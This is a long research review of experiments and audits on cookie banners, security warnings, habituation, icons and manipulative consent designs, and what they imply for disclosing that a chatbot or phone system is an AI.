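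The baseline banner listed "Cookie Settings", "Accept" and "Reject" with no highlighting, and had an "X" in the corner. The table gives the effect of each change during ordinary browsing, in percentage points.

| Banner | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" hidden behind the settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept" hidden behind the settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
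| "Accept" listed first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept" listed first, other buttons grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Reject" listed first | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |

Hiding an option had a much larger effect than changing its colour or place in the list. When "Reject" took an extra click, about two-thirds of the people who would have rejected cookies didn't. The same happened when "Accept" took an extra click. Most of those who stopped accepting closed the banner instead, so many people who accept cookies evidently don't want them enough to click twice.

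Highlighting had made a larger difference on the German site, nearly 12 percentage points on mobile devices for the banner with only an "Accept" option. But the plain version there displayed "Accept" as a text link rather than a highlighted button. Some visitors may not have recognised the link as something to click, in which case the comparison partly tested whether people could find the option.

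Farronato and colleagues also compared the same people's behavior on assigned sites and in their own browsing. Participants closed the baseline banner without choosing on 8% of assigned visits and 22% of ordinary ones. Studies that send people to a website can therefore overstate how much attention a notice normally gets. Even the 22% may be too low, because participants knew the extension would show them consent requests and received $7.50 for completing the study.

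The researchers also varied how often banners appeared. Half the participants saw one at most every ten minutes and the others at most every hour, but this had no significant effect on their choices. Participants overall closed banners more often as the week went on. This could be habituation or fading interest in the study, and the researchers had no group without banners to help tell these apart. The null result also covers only these two intervals, and even an hourly banner may be frequent enough to become routine.

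### What a click on "accept" means

A click is good evidence that somebody noticed something on the screen, but much weaker evidence that they read it or agreed with it. On the German site, Utz and colleagues looked at visitors who submitted a category banner with either everything or nothing selected, and found that most left the checkboxes as they were. When the boxes started empty, 0.16% of these visitors accepted everything, compared with 83.55% when the boxes started ticked.

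The researchers found a similar pattern in data from Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners to other websites. The data covered about three million decisions on 2,000 sites. The acceptance rate was 5.59% when the boxes started empty and 98.84% when they started ticked. This comparison was not randomised, but the similar pattern makes it unlikely that the German result was peculiar to one shop.

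Researchers can infer more from clicks that take effort. On the banners with ticked boxes, visitors who wanted to refuse everything had to make five or six extra clicks, yet the refusal rate was close to that on the binary banner. Those visitors probably understood that they were refusing something and cared about it. A person who accepts everything with one click may feel just as strongly, but researchers can't use the log to distinguish that person from someone in a hurry.

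The survey on the German site gives some idea of people's motives. The 61 respondents who had clicked the banner could give more than one reason. Forty-four said it was distracting them from the website, 16 thought the site would not work otherwise, 13 clicked out of habit, and 11 wanted to protect their privacy. Of the 49 who had not clicked, 20 had not noticed the banner and 11 didn't know what clicking would do.

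Many respondents also misunderstood the choice. Of the 94 who explained what they thought clicking "Decline" would do, 28 expected the site to shut them out and 12 expected no effect. Neither was true of this site, so they had presumably learned to expect it elsewhere. The respondents were only 110 volunteers, or 0.37% of the visitors who had responded to the banner or stayed for more than 30 seconds, so their answers are a poor guide to how common such misunderstandings are.

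The American participants gave more considered reasons. Their most common reason for accepting cookies was trust in the website, which 38.6% mentioned, followed by convenience at 21.9%. But the German survey asked why people had clicked at all, while the American one asked why they had accepted. People paid to take part in a study of consent may also think more about their choices, or at least feel that they should have a reason.

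Closing a banner is even harder to interpret. In the American study, 52.2% of participants believed that clicking the "X" meant rejecting cookies, and 21.7% believed it meant accepting them. American websites usually treat that click as acceptance, so a user could notice a banner, close it to reject cookies, and end up accepting them.

Some companies record a click on a cookie banner's "X" as "reject all". *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) analyses 14 months of logs from one of them, a banner supplier. When the banner blocked the page, more than 70% of recorded choices by users in countries covered by the GDPR were refusals. After the supplier let people read the page without answering, the rate fell to 55%. The paper attributes the fall to people who ignored the banner and so left no record.

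The refusal rate can fall even if nobody becomes more willing to accept cookies. Suppose 100 people see a blocking banner, and 70 refuse while 30 accept. The supplier then makes the banner easy to ignore, and 33 of the people who would have refused ignore it instead. The log now contains 37 refusals and 30 acceptances, so the refusal rate has fallen from 70% to 55%. In the real case, the supplier did not randomise the change, so something else may also have contributed to the fall.

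Not responding to a banner is also ambiguous. Before the German experiments began, about 85% of the site's visitors stayed for less than ten seconds, so some of those who didn't click must have left before they could have read the banner. Random assignment should spread these visitors evenly across the versions, which makes the comparisons fair. But the 97% who did not respond to the top bar can't all be counted as people who overlooked it.

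*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) gives two more reasons to doubt acceptance rates in experiments. People who accept out of habit will do so whatever the banner's design, which can hide the effect of a manipulative design. Participants who know they are in a study may also share data more freely because they expect the researchers to protect it. The second problem doesn't affect the German site, where visitors didn't know about the experiment when they chose.

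None of these studies measured all three steps of registering for the same large group of people.

| Study | Noticing | Understanding | Use in a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utz and colleagues | Partly: a click implies noticing, but doing nothing is ambiguous | Only in a survey of 110 volunteers | Choices for everyone, motives only for survey respondents |
| Böhme and Köpsell | Not separately from the answer | Not directly: response time and use of help as signs of thought | Consent or refusal |
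| Farronato and colleagues | Partly: participants were expecting banners | Survey questions on cookies and on closing the banner | Choices, with stated reasons |
| *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* | Only for people who clicked | Not measured | Choices, with closing counted as refusal |

### Europe's attempt to reduce the number of banners

Many Europeans are tired of cookie banners. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users by the German firm Bitkom Research, in which 76% found the banners annoying and only 34% considered cookie settings important. Many admitted they didn't understand the settings.

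The European Commission proposed a remedy on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It wanted to move the rules on cookie consent into the GDPR, let people refuse with one click, and make a website wait six months before asking again. Article 88b would also have required websites to obey a signal from the browser, so that people could set their preference once instead of answering on every site.

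The Council, which represents member state governments, removed the browser signal from its draft on 18 June 2026. PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, reported that this followed intense industry lobbying, with Google in a central role. noyb, a privacy campaign group, called the outcome "baffling" and expected it to leave Europeans making billions of extra clicks a year. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, had already urged governments to keep the provision, which it considered one of the few real simplifications in the package. In September, 19 digital rights groups asked lawmakers to adopt the Commission's plan, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

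EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October without restoring it. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that websites would no longer need consent for six listed purposes, such as measuring their audience or measuring ads matched only to the page's content. They would still need consent for most other cookies. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. Rudl (2026) summed up the governments' aim in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* as fewer cookie banners, but not too few.

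None of this is law as of December 2026, so Europeans still see the same banners as before. EU governments have announced their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own, and members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org.

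The American experiment supports the Commission's approach over the Council's. Participants took an average of 7.34 seconds to deal with a baseline banner in ordinary browsing and visited 53 sites a week. If every site had a banner, they would spend about six and a half minutes a week on them. Farronato and colleagues valued this time at roughly $4, based on the average American wage. They estimated that a single choice in the browser would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best banner they considered, mainly because of the time saved. In their survey, 62.4% of participants preferred browser-level tools.

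These sums depend on a model of what people want and on valuing every second at a worker's hourly pay, which seems high for time spent closing banners. The model's best banner would also treat closing it as acceptance, which would conflict with the GDPR's requirement of a clear act of consent. But the basic argument doesn't depend on the exact figures. The Council's four-month wait limits how often one site can ask again after a refusal, but it doesn't stop the other 52 sites a person visits that week from asking.

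### What carries over to AI notices

The finding about position probably transfers to chatbots. People responded to the banner that covered what they were reading, so they should be more likely to notice a label next to the text box or among the replies than one in the page header. This inference rests on clicks on a shopping site, and a test in a chat window would need to ask people what they had seen. Phone callers listen more closely at some moments, such as just before the first triage question, so a disclosure may work better then.

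The findings on obstruction are a less certain guide for AI disclosures. Obstructing the page made people respond, but mainly because they wanted the banner out of the way. On the German site, the median response to a banner without checkboxes came after four or five seconds, which is long enough to read "You are chatting with an AI" but too short to consider what several companies might do with one's data. A blocking notice might therefore work for an identity disclosure but fail for a longer explanation of the system's purpose, which people would dismiss just as quickly.

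The number of sites asking also matters, because people carry habits from one notice to the next. A business that writes a good AI notice can't control how many poor ones its customers have already dismissed. On a European website, a visitor may have to close a cookie banner before reaching the chatbot. If Böhme and Köpsell are right, an AI notice designed to look like that banner is likely to get the same automatic response. The standard icons that the Commission recommends for AI disclosures become easier to recognise with familiarity, but they may also become easier to ignore once they are on every chatbot. Laboratory experiments on repetition can test this more directly than banner logs.

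Acceptance rates don't show whether a notice that only informs has worked, such as the German study's banner with a statement and an "X". Someone who read the statement and kept shopping had responded sensibly, but looked the same in the log as someone who never saw it. A company therefore can't prove that its AI notice works by counting how many people dismiss it.

The results on hidden options are relevant when an AI notice comes with a choice, such as asking for a human receptionist. An extra click stopped about two-thirds of Americans from choosing an option they would otherwise have taken. If a clinic offers "reception" only after two menus, few callers may ask for it, but that would be weak evidence that the rest were happy to talk to a machine.

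## Experiments on when notices appear, how often they repeat and what form they take

Researchers have measured memory and attention more directly in experiments on privacy notices and security warnings than they could with cookie-banner logs. None of these experiments involved a conversation with an AI, so they are evidence about attention and memory in general.

### Before, during or after

Information usually helps more before a decision than after it. In a laboratory experiment on online shopping, participants bought from websites that differed in price and privacy. The researchers varied whether an icon showing a site's privacy level appeared before or after the shopper chose a site. This timing significantly affected how much extra people would pay for better privacy. It mattered less for people willing to look at several sites, presumably because they could still switch after seeing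 the icon. Shoppers also paid more attention to the icons when they were buying something sensitive.

People calling a clinic can undo less than those shoppers could. If they learn at the end of a triage call that the voice was an AI, they can't take back what they have already told it.

Rebecca Balebako and colleagues tested how the timing of a notice affects people's memory of it. Balebako described the work at the US Federal Trade Commission's *Putting Disclosures to the Test Workshop* (2016). The team built a simple quiz app about African-American scientists and inventors, with a notice that the app shared the user's browser history with advertising networks. They randomly assigned people to see the notice in the app store, on opening the app, during the quiz, after it, or not at all. The notice looked the same each time.

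The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with 277 people who used a simulated phone in a web browser and again with 126 who installed the app on their own phones, according to the slides in the FTC's *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016). The web participants answered some questions about privacy as a distraction before the memory test, while the phone users received the test by email 24 hours later. Both groups answered multiple-choice questions about the app, including what the notice contained.

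In both versions, people who saw the notice in the app store did not do significantly better than people who never saw it. Those who saw it on opening the app, during the quiz or afterwards all did better than people who saw no notice. Even so, only about 25% of web participants recognised the content of the notice, and a little over 40% did in the best group, although most participants said they would want to know about and remember it. The team later tried other designs for the store notice, which people remembered better, but still not as well as a notice during use.

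Without the group that saw no notice, Balebako's team could have mistaken lucky guesses for memory, because people often "recognise" things they have never seen. David Hyman, a law professor, told the same FTC workshop about a 2012 survey on the labels that search engines put on advertisements. A third of respondents said they had seen the label "Commercial ads" in the past month, although no search engine had ever used it.

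The difference is more likely to come from people in an app store being busy getting the app than from the age of the store notice. That notice was slightly older than the others at the time of the test, but this can't explain much of the difference. On the phones, the test came a day later, and the store notice was probably only minutes older than the one at launch. The Behavioural Insights Team also found that badly timed prompts were one of the barriers to making active choices online.

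The result fits Schaub's preference for just-in-time notices over notices at installation. But it gives no reason to prefer a notice during use to one at launch, since the researchers found no significant difference between them. They may have had too few participants to detect one. If the five groups were of equal size, each had about 55 people in the web version and 25 in the phone version, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

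For a clinic, a leaflet at registration resembles the store notice, and the greeting on the call resembles the notice at launch. The greeting therefore seems the better choice, but these experiments don't show whether a second notice just before the triage questions would help. They also measured only memory. People remembered a notice after the quiz as well as one before it, but by then it was too late to help them decide whether to start. Balebako suggested using late notices for summaries, such as telling players that a game had collected their location 1,000 times in the past day. A clinic could similarly send a text after the call listing what the AI recorded, so the patient could correct any mistakes.

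### How habituation works

The main argument against repeating a notice is habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain habituation with a psychological theory from 1970.

When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. When they later see something similar, they automatically and unconsciously compare it with this model. If it matches, the brain suppresses its response, and people rely on memory instead of looking again. If it doesn't match, the warning seems new and people pay attention again.

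Forgetting also weakens a person's mental model of the warning. After a day without seeing it, they should find it slightly unfamiliar and look at it more closely, an effect called recovery. But each time they see the warning again, the model becomes more stable, so the theory predicts that recovery will shrink from one day to the next.

The theory suggests keeping people's attention by leaving longer gaps between notices or changing how they look. Researchers call a warning that changes its appearance polymorphic.

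### A week of warnings in a brain scanner

Attention to warnings can fall very quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply when people saw a warning for only the second time, and dropped further after that. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* describes related work by Anderson's team in which people habituated more to security warnings than to images of ordinary software.

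Those experiments each took place in a single session, so they could not measure recovery. Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time each day for five days, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each person saw 40 different warnings four times a day. Twenty always looked the same, and the other 20 changed, appearing with a symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle or with a zoom. Participants had three seconds to look at each warning and rated how severe its content was.

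To separate habituation from tiredness, the researchers mixed in 20 pictures of software each day that were new to participants. A tired person would respond less to every image, but a habituated person would respond less only to the familiar ones.

Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as warnings repeated within a session, and eye tracking showed a similar decline. People's eyes came to rest on each warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, a fall of about 19%. Within a day, the number of these fixations fell by about 0.25 each time a warning reappeared, for a total drop of about 0.75 by the fourth showing. It rose by 0.37 overnight, recovering about half of the day's loss.

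The evidence on whether recovery shrinks is mixed. Recovery shrank in the eye-tracking data. The brain scans showed no clear trend, although recovery was no longer significant by the fifth day.

People also habituated to the changing warnings, but more slowly. Their attention didn't recover any better overnight, which the researchers had expected. Changing a notice's appearance seems to slow the loss of attention without helping to restore it, so a designer who wants both would also need to leave gaps between notices.

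The experiment was very artificial. Participants lay in a scanner and saw 260 images a day, far more than anyone would in ordinary life. They also had to rate the warnings, so they couldn't ignore them completely. The experiment shows how attention fades, but not whether people then make worse decisions.

### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

Vance and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment, with students who used their own Android phones. Each weekday for three weeks, participants visited an app store, installed three of the ten apps on offer and ranked them. The researchers had built the store but claimed to have no connection with it.

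Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The permissions ranged from harmless ones, such as changing the wallpaper, to alarming ones, such as charging purchases to the user's credit card or recording sound through the microphone at any time. The instructions told participants to reject any app with one of four risky permissions and warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. Participants also had to pass a quiz on which permissions were risky. Anyone who later installed a risky app had therefore either missed the warning or decided to disregard it.

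The analysis covered 102 people, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day for three weeks. The warning always had the same design for 55 of them and changed each time for the other 47, with 16 variations in all, half of them animated. Both groups rejected 87% of risky apps at the start. By the end, the group with the unchanging design rejected 55% and the group with the changing design rejected 76%.

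The unchanging version kept the same design, but its list of permissions, the part that mattered, was different for each app. People apparently stopped checking the contents because the warning looked familiar. Vance and colleagues summarise an earlier online experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

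This could be a serious problem for AI notices. Suppose a clinic's chat window always opens with a grey box stating that the assistant is an AI that books appointments. If the clinic later lets the assistant advise on symptoms and adds a sentence about this to the same box, regular users are the least likely to see it.

The decline could also be a "crying wolf" effect. None of the risky apps did any harm, so participants may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that the changing warnings were just as false, yet people kept heeding them much more. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, this is a good argument that false alarms didn't cause the 21-point gap between them. It doesn't explain the 11-point fall among people who saw the changing design, which could come from habituation, false alarms or boredom with the task.

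Participants also tended to reject more of the risky apps after a break of a day or more, which is consistent with the recovery seen in the scanner. Everyone in the changing group said they had noticed the changes, and the design still worked. But three weeks is short compared with how long people use a chatbot, and all 16 variations might be familiar after a few months.

People may carry habits over between security warnings that look alike, as Böhme and Köpsell believe they do between licence agreements and consent requests. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people remembered how they had answered earlier security warnings and answered new ones the same way, even when the risk was different. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues point out that design guidelines call for notifications and warnings to look consistent, so people could be habituated to a warning they have never seen.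 The researchers proposed a brain-imaging experiment to measure this. Android users in one large sample received an average of nearly 26 notifications a day, so an AI notice in the phone's standard style could look familiar the first time it appears.

### Browser warnings that people heed

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) observed more than 25 million real security warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers and found that people often heeded them. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and past a quarter of Chrome's equivalent warnings. They also continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about SSL, the encryption that protects a connection to a website.

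Even the users who continued weren't necessarily careless. A browser can warn about a legitimate website that criminals have temporarily compromised or whose owner has set up its encryption badly, and a user who knows the site may have a good reason to go ahead.

The figures also varied with design and repetition. People continued past Chrome's SSL warning much more often than past Firefox's. They were least likely to heed the warning for the most common SSL error, which Akhawe and Felt took as a sign of fatigue.

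Browser warnings have several advantages over a typical AI notice. They block the page, most people see them only occasionally, and the user can sensibly respond by leaving. A label above a chat window appears on every visit, whether or not anything is wrong, and the user usually has nothing to do about it. A warning that the system has twice misheard the name of a medicine would be closer to a browser warning, because it would appear only when there was a problem, and the caller could spell out the name or ask for a person.

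### Why people ignore a notice, and what to do about it

People may ignore a notice because they no longer see it, are tired of notices, or already know what it contains. Each reason needs a different remedy, and the wrong remedy can make the problem worse.

Habituation is mostly involuntary. A person may want the information and still fail to look, because the notice matches what they remember. Changing the notice's appearance or showing it less often should help. Changing its appearance seems to conflict with the European Commission's preference for standard icons, but Anderson's and Vance's teams kept the message and changed only its colour, movement or surroundings. A designer may be able to vary the same features while keeping the standard icon and wording, though researchers would need to test whether people still recognised the notice.

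Notice fatigue is a response to the total number of notices. People see that another one has appeared and dismiss it because they have had enough. In an experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those later said this was because they saw warnings every day. Such people need fewer notices, and a jiggling one would probably annoy them more. Microsoft's guidelines, described in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, allow a warning to interrupt users only when they absolutely need to be involved and the warning can realistically help them make a better decision.

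Ignoring a notice can also be reasonable if it only repeats what the user already knows. Making such a notice more striking would waste the user's time. It is best to drop the notice or save it for when there is something new to report, such as an AI taking over a conversation from a staff member.

However, people can be wrong about whether a notice contains anything new. Mariea Grubbs Hoy, an advertising researcher, told the FTC workshop about 29 people with seasonal allergies who looked at a website for a fictitious allergy drug. In a survey afterwards, 80% claimed to have read at least half of the risk information. Eye tracking showed that eight had read none of it and most of the others had only glanced at it. Interviews suggested that many thought they already knew the risks of allergy drugs. The researchers had included some unusual risks, but almost nobody read them. Hoy recommended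 putting unfamiliar information early and signalling that it is new.

There is some evidence that people engage more with repeated notices when they include new information. *Helping Smartphone Users Manage their Privacy through Nudges*, a dissertation, covers experiments with messages that told people which apps had used their personal data. It reports that people engaged less as the messages repeated, but were more likely to engage with a repeated message if it contained something new, such as an app that earlier messages had not mentioned.

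To find out why people ignore a particular notice, a researcher could change one thing at a time. If people look again when only the design changes, the cause was habituation. If they look again when the researcher removes other notices, the cause was probably fatigue. If only new content makes them look again, they may have been right to ignore the old content.

### Icons and wording

A notice's form also affects whether people understand it. An icon takes up little space and works across languages, but users may misread it. *Toggles, Dollar Signs, and Triangles* (Habib, Zou and colleagues, 2021) tested icons and short texts for telling website visitors that they have a choice about their personal data. California had recently given residents the right to stop companies from selling that data, and regulators wanted an icon for that right.

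| Study | Participants | What the researchers tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icons | 520 | 11 new icons and two existing ones, with and without text | A stylised toggle switch suggested choice, but people often misunderstood icons without text |
| Texts | 540 | 16 short texts without an icon | People mostly understood "Privacy Options", "Privacy Choices" and "Personal Info Choices" |
| Combinations | 1,468 | 23 pairs of icon and text on the page of a fictitious shoe shop | A blue toggle with "Privacy Options" best conveyed that there were privacy choices |
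| The state's icon | 421 | A similar toggle proposed by California's attorney general | People were much more likely to mistake it for a working switch |

Since 2010, an American advertising industry group has required its members to put its AdChoices icon on targeted advertisements to show that people can opt out. About ten years later, participants in these studies misunderstood this familiar icon and thought it offered more information rather than a choice. Icons with dollar signs also misled people about what would happen if they clicked.

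Small design changes mattered too. The attorney general's office based its icon on the researchers' early results but altered the toggle, and many people then mistook it for a working switch. In December 2020, the office recommended the researchers' original version instead. A standard AI icon would need similar testing, with text beside it, before regulators asked every company to use it.

These studies tested whether participants understood the icons but not whether they would notice them unprompted, since the researchers drew attention to the icons by asking about them. Habib and colleagues cite separate work on phones in which the size, position and colour of the AdChoices icon affected its visibility. A notice behind a link is even less likely to be seen. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* cites the experiment in *Bolder is Better*, which used a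 fitness-tracking app, as confirmation that people rarely read notices they have to click to see.

Plain words generally work better than vague ones. Hyman and a colleague asked people whether labels shown without context meant that a company had paid for the content. The share who said yes was 89% for "Paid Ad", 79% for "Sponsored", 64% for "Brand Voice" and 57% for "Partner". This supports the Commission's objection to "assistant" as a label for an AI, although researchers would need to test AI labels separately.

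Some people misidentify an advertisement even when it is clearly labelled. Hyman's team also added a large grey bar with "paid ad" in bold black letters to an advertisement that looked like a *Forbes* article. The share of people who recognised it as an advertisement rose from 40% to 56%, but a third still thought it was unpaid content.

### Speech, sound and vibration

A notice given in two forms at once may reach people who would miss one of them. Nathaniel Evans, an advertising researcher, expected this to work in a children's online game that promoted Pop-Tarts. He asked 202 parents to play the game for three minutes. Some saw no disclosure, some saw a line of moving text telling children that the game was an advertisement, and some saw the text and heard a voice repeat it every ten seconds.

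Parents who received either disclosure were better at recognising the game as advertising than those who received none. But the text worked better without the voice. Evans thinks the voice competed with the game's own sounds while parents were concentrating on playing. Repetition may also have contributed, since a message that plays every ten seconds is heard about 18 times in three minutes. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the parents who heard the voice also heard it repeat.

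Sound can still help when it is brief and less is competing for people's attention. In an experiment on choosing smartphone apps, some people saw or heard a simple indicator of how much access to the phone each app requested. People without an indicator chose only by the apps' ratings, while those with either kind sometimes avoided apps that requested more access. Neither the visual nor the audio indicator slowed them down.

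A vibration can carry much less information. It can draw attention to a notice, but people can't tell from it that a voice is an AI unless they already know what the vibration means. On the clinic call, a buzz from the handset would first need a spoken explanation, which a patient who phones twice a year would probably forget by the next call.

A spoken notice can include its own explanation, but unlike a label on a screen, it doesn't stay available to someone who missed it. A patient who was looking for a pen during the greeting can't go back to it, and one who heard only half of it may not know what they missed.

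Speech also takes up the caller's time, because a caller has to wait for the voice to finish, while a reader can skip a label. Repeating a five-second notice every minute to keep callers aware of it would use a twelfth of the call and interrupt them as they spoke. A continuous background tone takes no extra time, but people have to learn what it means, and they are likely to stop noticing a sound that never changes.

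A spoken notice therefore has to be short, and it should come when the caller is listening and there is no other sound. The start of the call is quiet, but some callers aren't listening yet because they are getting ready to speak. A clinic's system could identify itself as an AI in the greeting and then, just before the triage questions, explain who will read the answers. It could repeat either sentence on request, so that callers who heard it the first time don't have to hear it again.

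## Audits and experiments on manipulative notice design

A clinic that wants callers to know its receptionist is an AI can use the findings on timing, repetition and form to make the notice harder to miss. A company that doesn't want customers to think much about its use of AI can use the same findings to make its notice less effective, by putting it where few people look and wording it vaguely.

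Researchers call such designs dark patterns, but they disagree about whether intent matters. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, apply the term to interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, audit companion apps using a broader definition, which covers any interface that distorts people's choices or the flow of information in ways that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. The broader definition is easier for an outsider to apply, because an outsider can see how big a label is but usually can't tell why the designer made it that size.

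### How a notice can comply and still fail

Suppose the clinic's chat window has to disclose that it uses AI and offer a human receptionist. It could do both and still make patients likely to miss them. The button "Continue with our assistant" could be large and blue, with "Contact reception" as a grey link beneath it. A box accepting AI triage could be ticked by default. Patients who want reception could have to go through three more screens. The window could also say "assistant" instead of "AI" and explain the word in small, pale type at the bottom.

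Unequally prominent buttons, pre-ticked boxes and extra steps distort users' choices, so they matter only when a notice offers a choice. Vague wording and faint type can make any notice ineffective, including one that only informs. Most of the experiments are about choices, which are easier to count.

A regulator might well reject the clinic's window, since the European Commission's guidelines already say that a notice people can easily miss isn't good enough. But somebody has to inspect it first, and the history of cookie banners suggests this can take years.

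### An audit of consent pop-ups

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues ran a program that visited the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK in September 2019, 16 months after the GDPR took effect. The program recorded 680 consent pop-ups from the five most common suppliers.

The researchers checked three conditions they considered the legal minimum. Visitors had to consent through a clear action, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked by default. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

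The main problem was that sites made it hard to refuse. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% let visitors reject everything in as few clicks as it took to accept. Optional boxes were pre-ticked on 56.2% of sites. About a third treated something other than a clear choice as consent, and 16.8% treated simply visiting the site as consent.

Even a careful visitor would have struggled to make an informed choice. Sites that listed the outside companies receiving data named a median of 315. Where sites described these companies, reading the descriptions would have taken about 32 minutes on average.

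The program counted clicks and ticked boxes but didn't measure the colour, size or prominence of buttons, so the true rate of compliance was probably lower than 11.8%. An audit of AI labels would have the same problem if its program only checked whether the words "This is AI" appear on a page, because it would pass a label in pale grey type.

Results also varied by supplier. None of the 83 sites using Crownpeak met the minimum, compared with 73 of the 279 using QuantCast. Some suppliers' set-up tools let a website count inaction as consent even after its owner had set the pop-up to check for visitors from the EU, so an owner could break the law just by accepting what the software offered.

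### Removing the "reject" button

Nouwens and colleagues recruited 40 people in the United States, most of them students, to measure how such designs affect people's answers. A browser extension added pop-ups to the websites the participants visited, and the researchers asked them to answer according to their preferences. Each participant saw eight designs, four times each.

Removing "reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. People could still refuse on a later page, but 93.1% of interactions never went past the first.

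This agrees with Farronato and colleagues, who found that hiding options behind an extra click was the most effective dark pattern they tested. But participants here were told to answer, and the pop-up reappeared up to five times if they ignored it. With no visible option to refuse, accepting was probably the easiest way to dismiss it. The effect may be smaller where people can ignore the question, but a patient who needs an appointment may have few alternatives.

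Blocking the page with a pop-up didn't change how people answered the question, but it made them less likely to ignore it. They ignored 28 pop-ups that blocked the page, compared with 106 banners that left it usable.

More detail on the first page made people less willing to accept. Acceptance fell by 9 points when the page listed the purposes of the data collection, by 20 when it listed the companies involved, and by 12 when it listed both. There is no obvious reason why listing both should have a smaller effect than listing the companies alone, and the study had only 40 participants, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

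Afterwards, the researchers showed participants a record of their answers and asked whether it matched their ideal settings. The five who had always accepted or always refused agreed that it did. Among the rest, many agreed only somewhat and 11 disagreed. Participants most often attributed a mismatch to the design of the pop-ups, and some felt the pop-ups had forced them to accept.

### A highlighted button that selects everything

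Machuletz and Böhme (2020), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested a subtler design they had found on a German airline's website. The checkboxes started empty, as the law requires, but a bright yellow button was labelled "Select all and confirm". Next to it, a colourless button with grey text confirmed only what the visitor had ticked.

The experiment took place in lecture halls in Austria and Germany in January 2019. The researchers told 150 computer science students that they were testing a flight search website and showed each student one of three consent dialogs at random.

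| Result | Three purposes, no yellow button | Three purposes, yellow button | One purpose, yellow button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 52 | 50 | 48 |
| Agreed to everything | 23.1% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| Agreed to nothing | 50.0% | 32.0% | 41.7% |
| Correctly recalled what they had agreed to | 90.0% | 73.5% | 60.9% |
| Median response time | 7.2 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The yellow button more than doubled the share of people who agreed to all three purposes. This comparison can't separate the effect of the colour from that of the shortcut, because people without the button had to tick three boxes to accept everything. Some people who clicked the button may have wanted to accept everything anyway and welcomed a quicker way to do it.

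The memory results suggest that convenience isn't the whole explanation. Only 55.6% of people who saw three purposes and clicked the yellow button correctly recalled what they had agreed to. When the researchers told participants what they had accepted, regret rose significantly in the group with the button, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but not in the group without it. In the two groups that had the button, 19 of the 55 people who clicked it had already ticked at least one box, a step the button made pointless.

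This is better evidence of what people understand than cookie banner logs. A log would have recorded every click on the yellow button as consent, even though nearly half of the people who clicked it were wrong about what they had agreed to.

The number of purposes mattered less than the researchers had expected. People took longer with three purposes than with one but didn't find the task significantly harder. A short notice can probably cover a few points, such as what the system is and who will read the conversation, without overwhelming people.

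Even the plainer dialog seems to have put some pressure on people. Of the participants who agreed to at least one purpose, only 32% said they had known they could refuse them all, and this share didn't differ significantly between the groups with and without the button. The students knew more about computers than most people do, so the general public may be easier to mislead.

### Mild and aggressive pressure

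Luguri and Strahilevitz tested how far a company can push people before they object. They offered American participants a data protection and identity theft plan, using no dark patterns for some, mild ones for others and aggressive ones for the rest. According to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake. The researchers took no payment and explained the deception afterwards.

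According to Strahilevitz's slides for the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of people who saw the mild dark patterns and 42% of those who saw the aggressive ones. Counting everyone who abandoned the study as having refused lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%.

The gap between the two sets of figures implies that roughly one in eight people in the aggressive group gave up, but very few in the mild group did. Mild dark patterns still more than doubled acceptance. A regulator that waits for complaints would probably hear about the aggressive designs first and might never hear about the mild ones.

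Less educated participants were also more susceptible. Other researchers have found no link between education and the ability to spot dark patterns, although people can spot one and still be influenced by it. If the first result holds for AI notices, an average across all users could hide a larger failure among the people who most need the notice.

### Small labels on AI products

There is less evidence on AI notices. Gausen and colleagues saw small type on Claude and Character.AI in January 2026, but they relied on one screenshot of each product. The Character.AI label, "This is A.I.", is clearly worded, so any weakness lies in its appearance. The researchers didn't compare its size with that of other text or ask users whether they had seen it.

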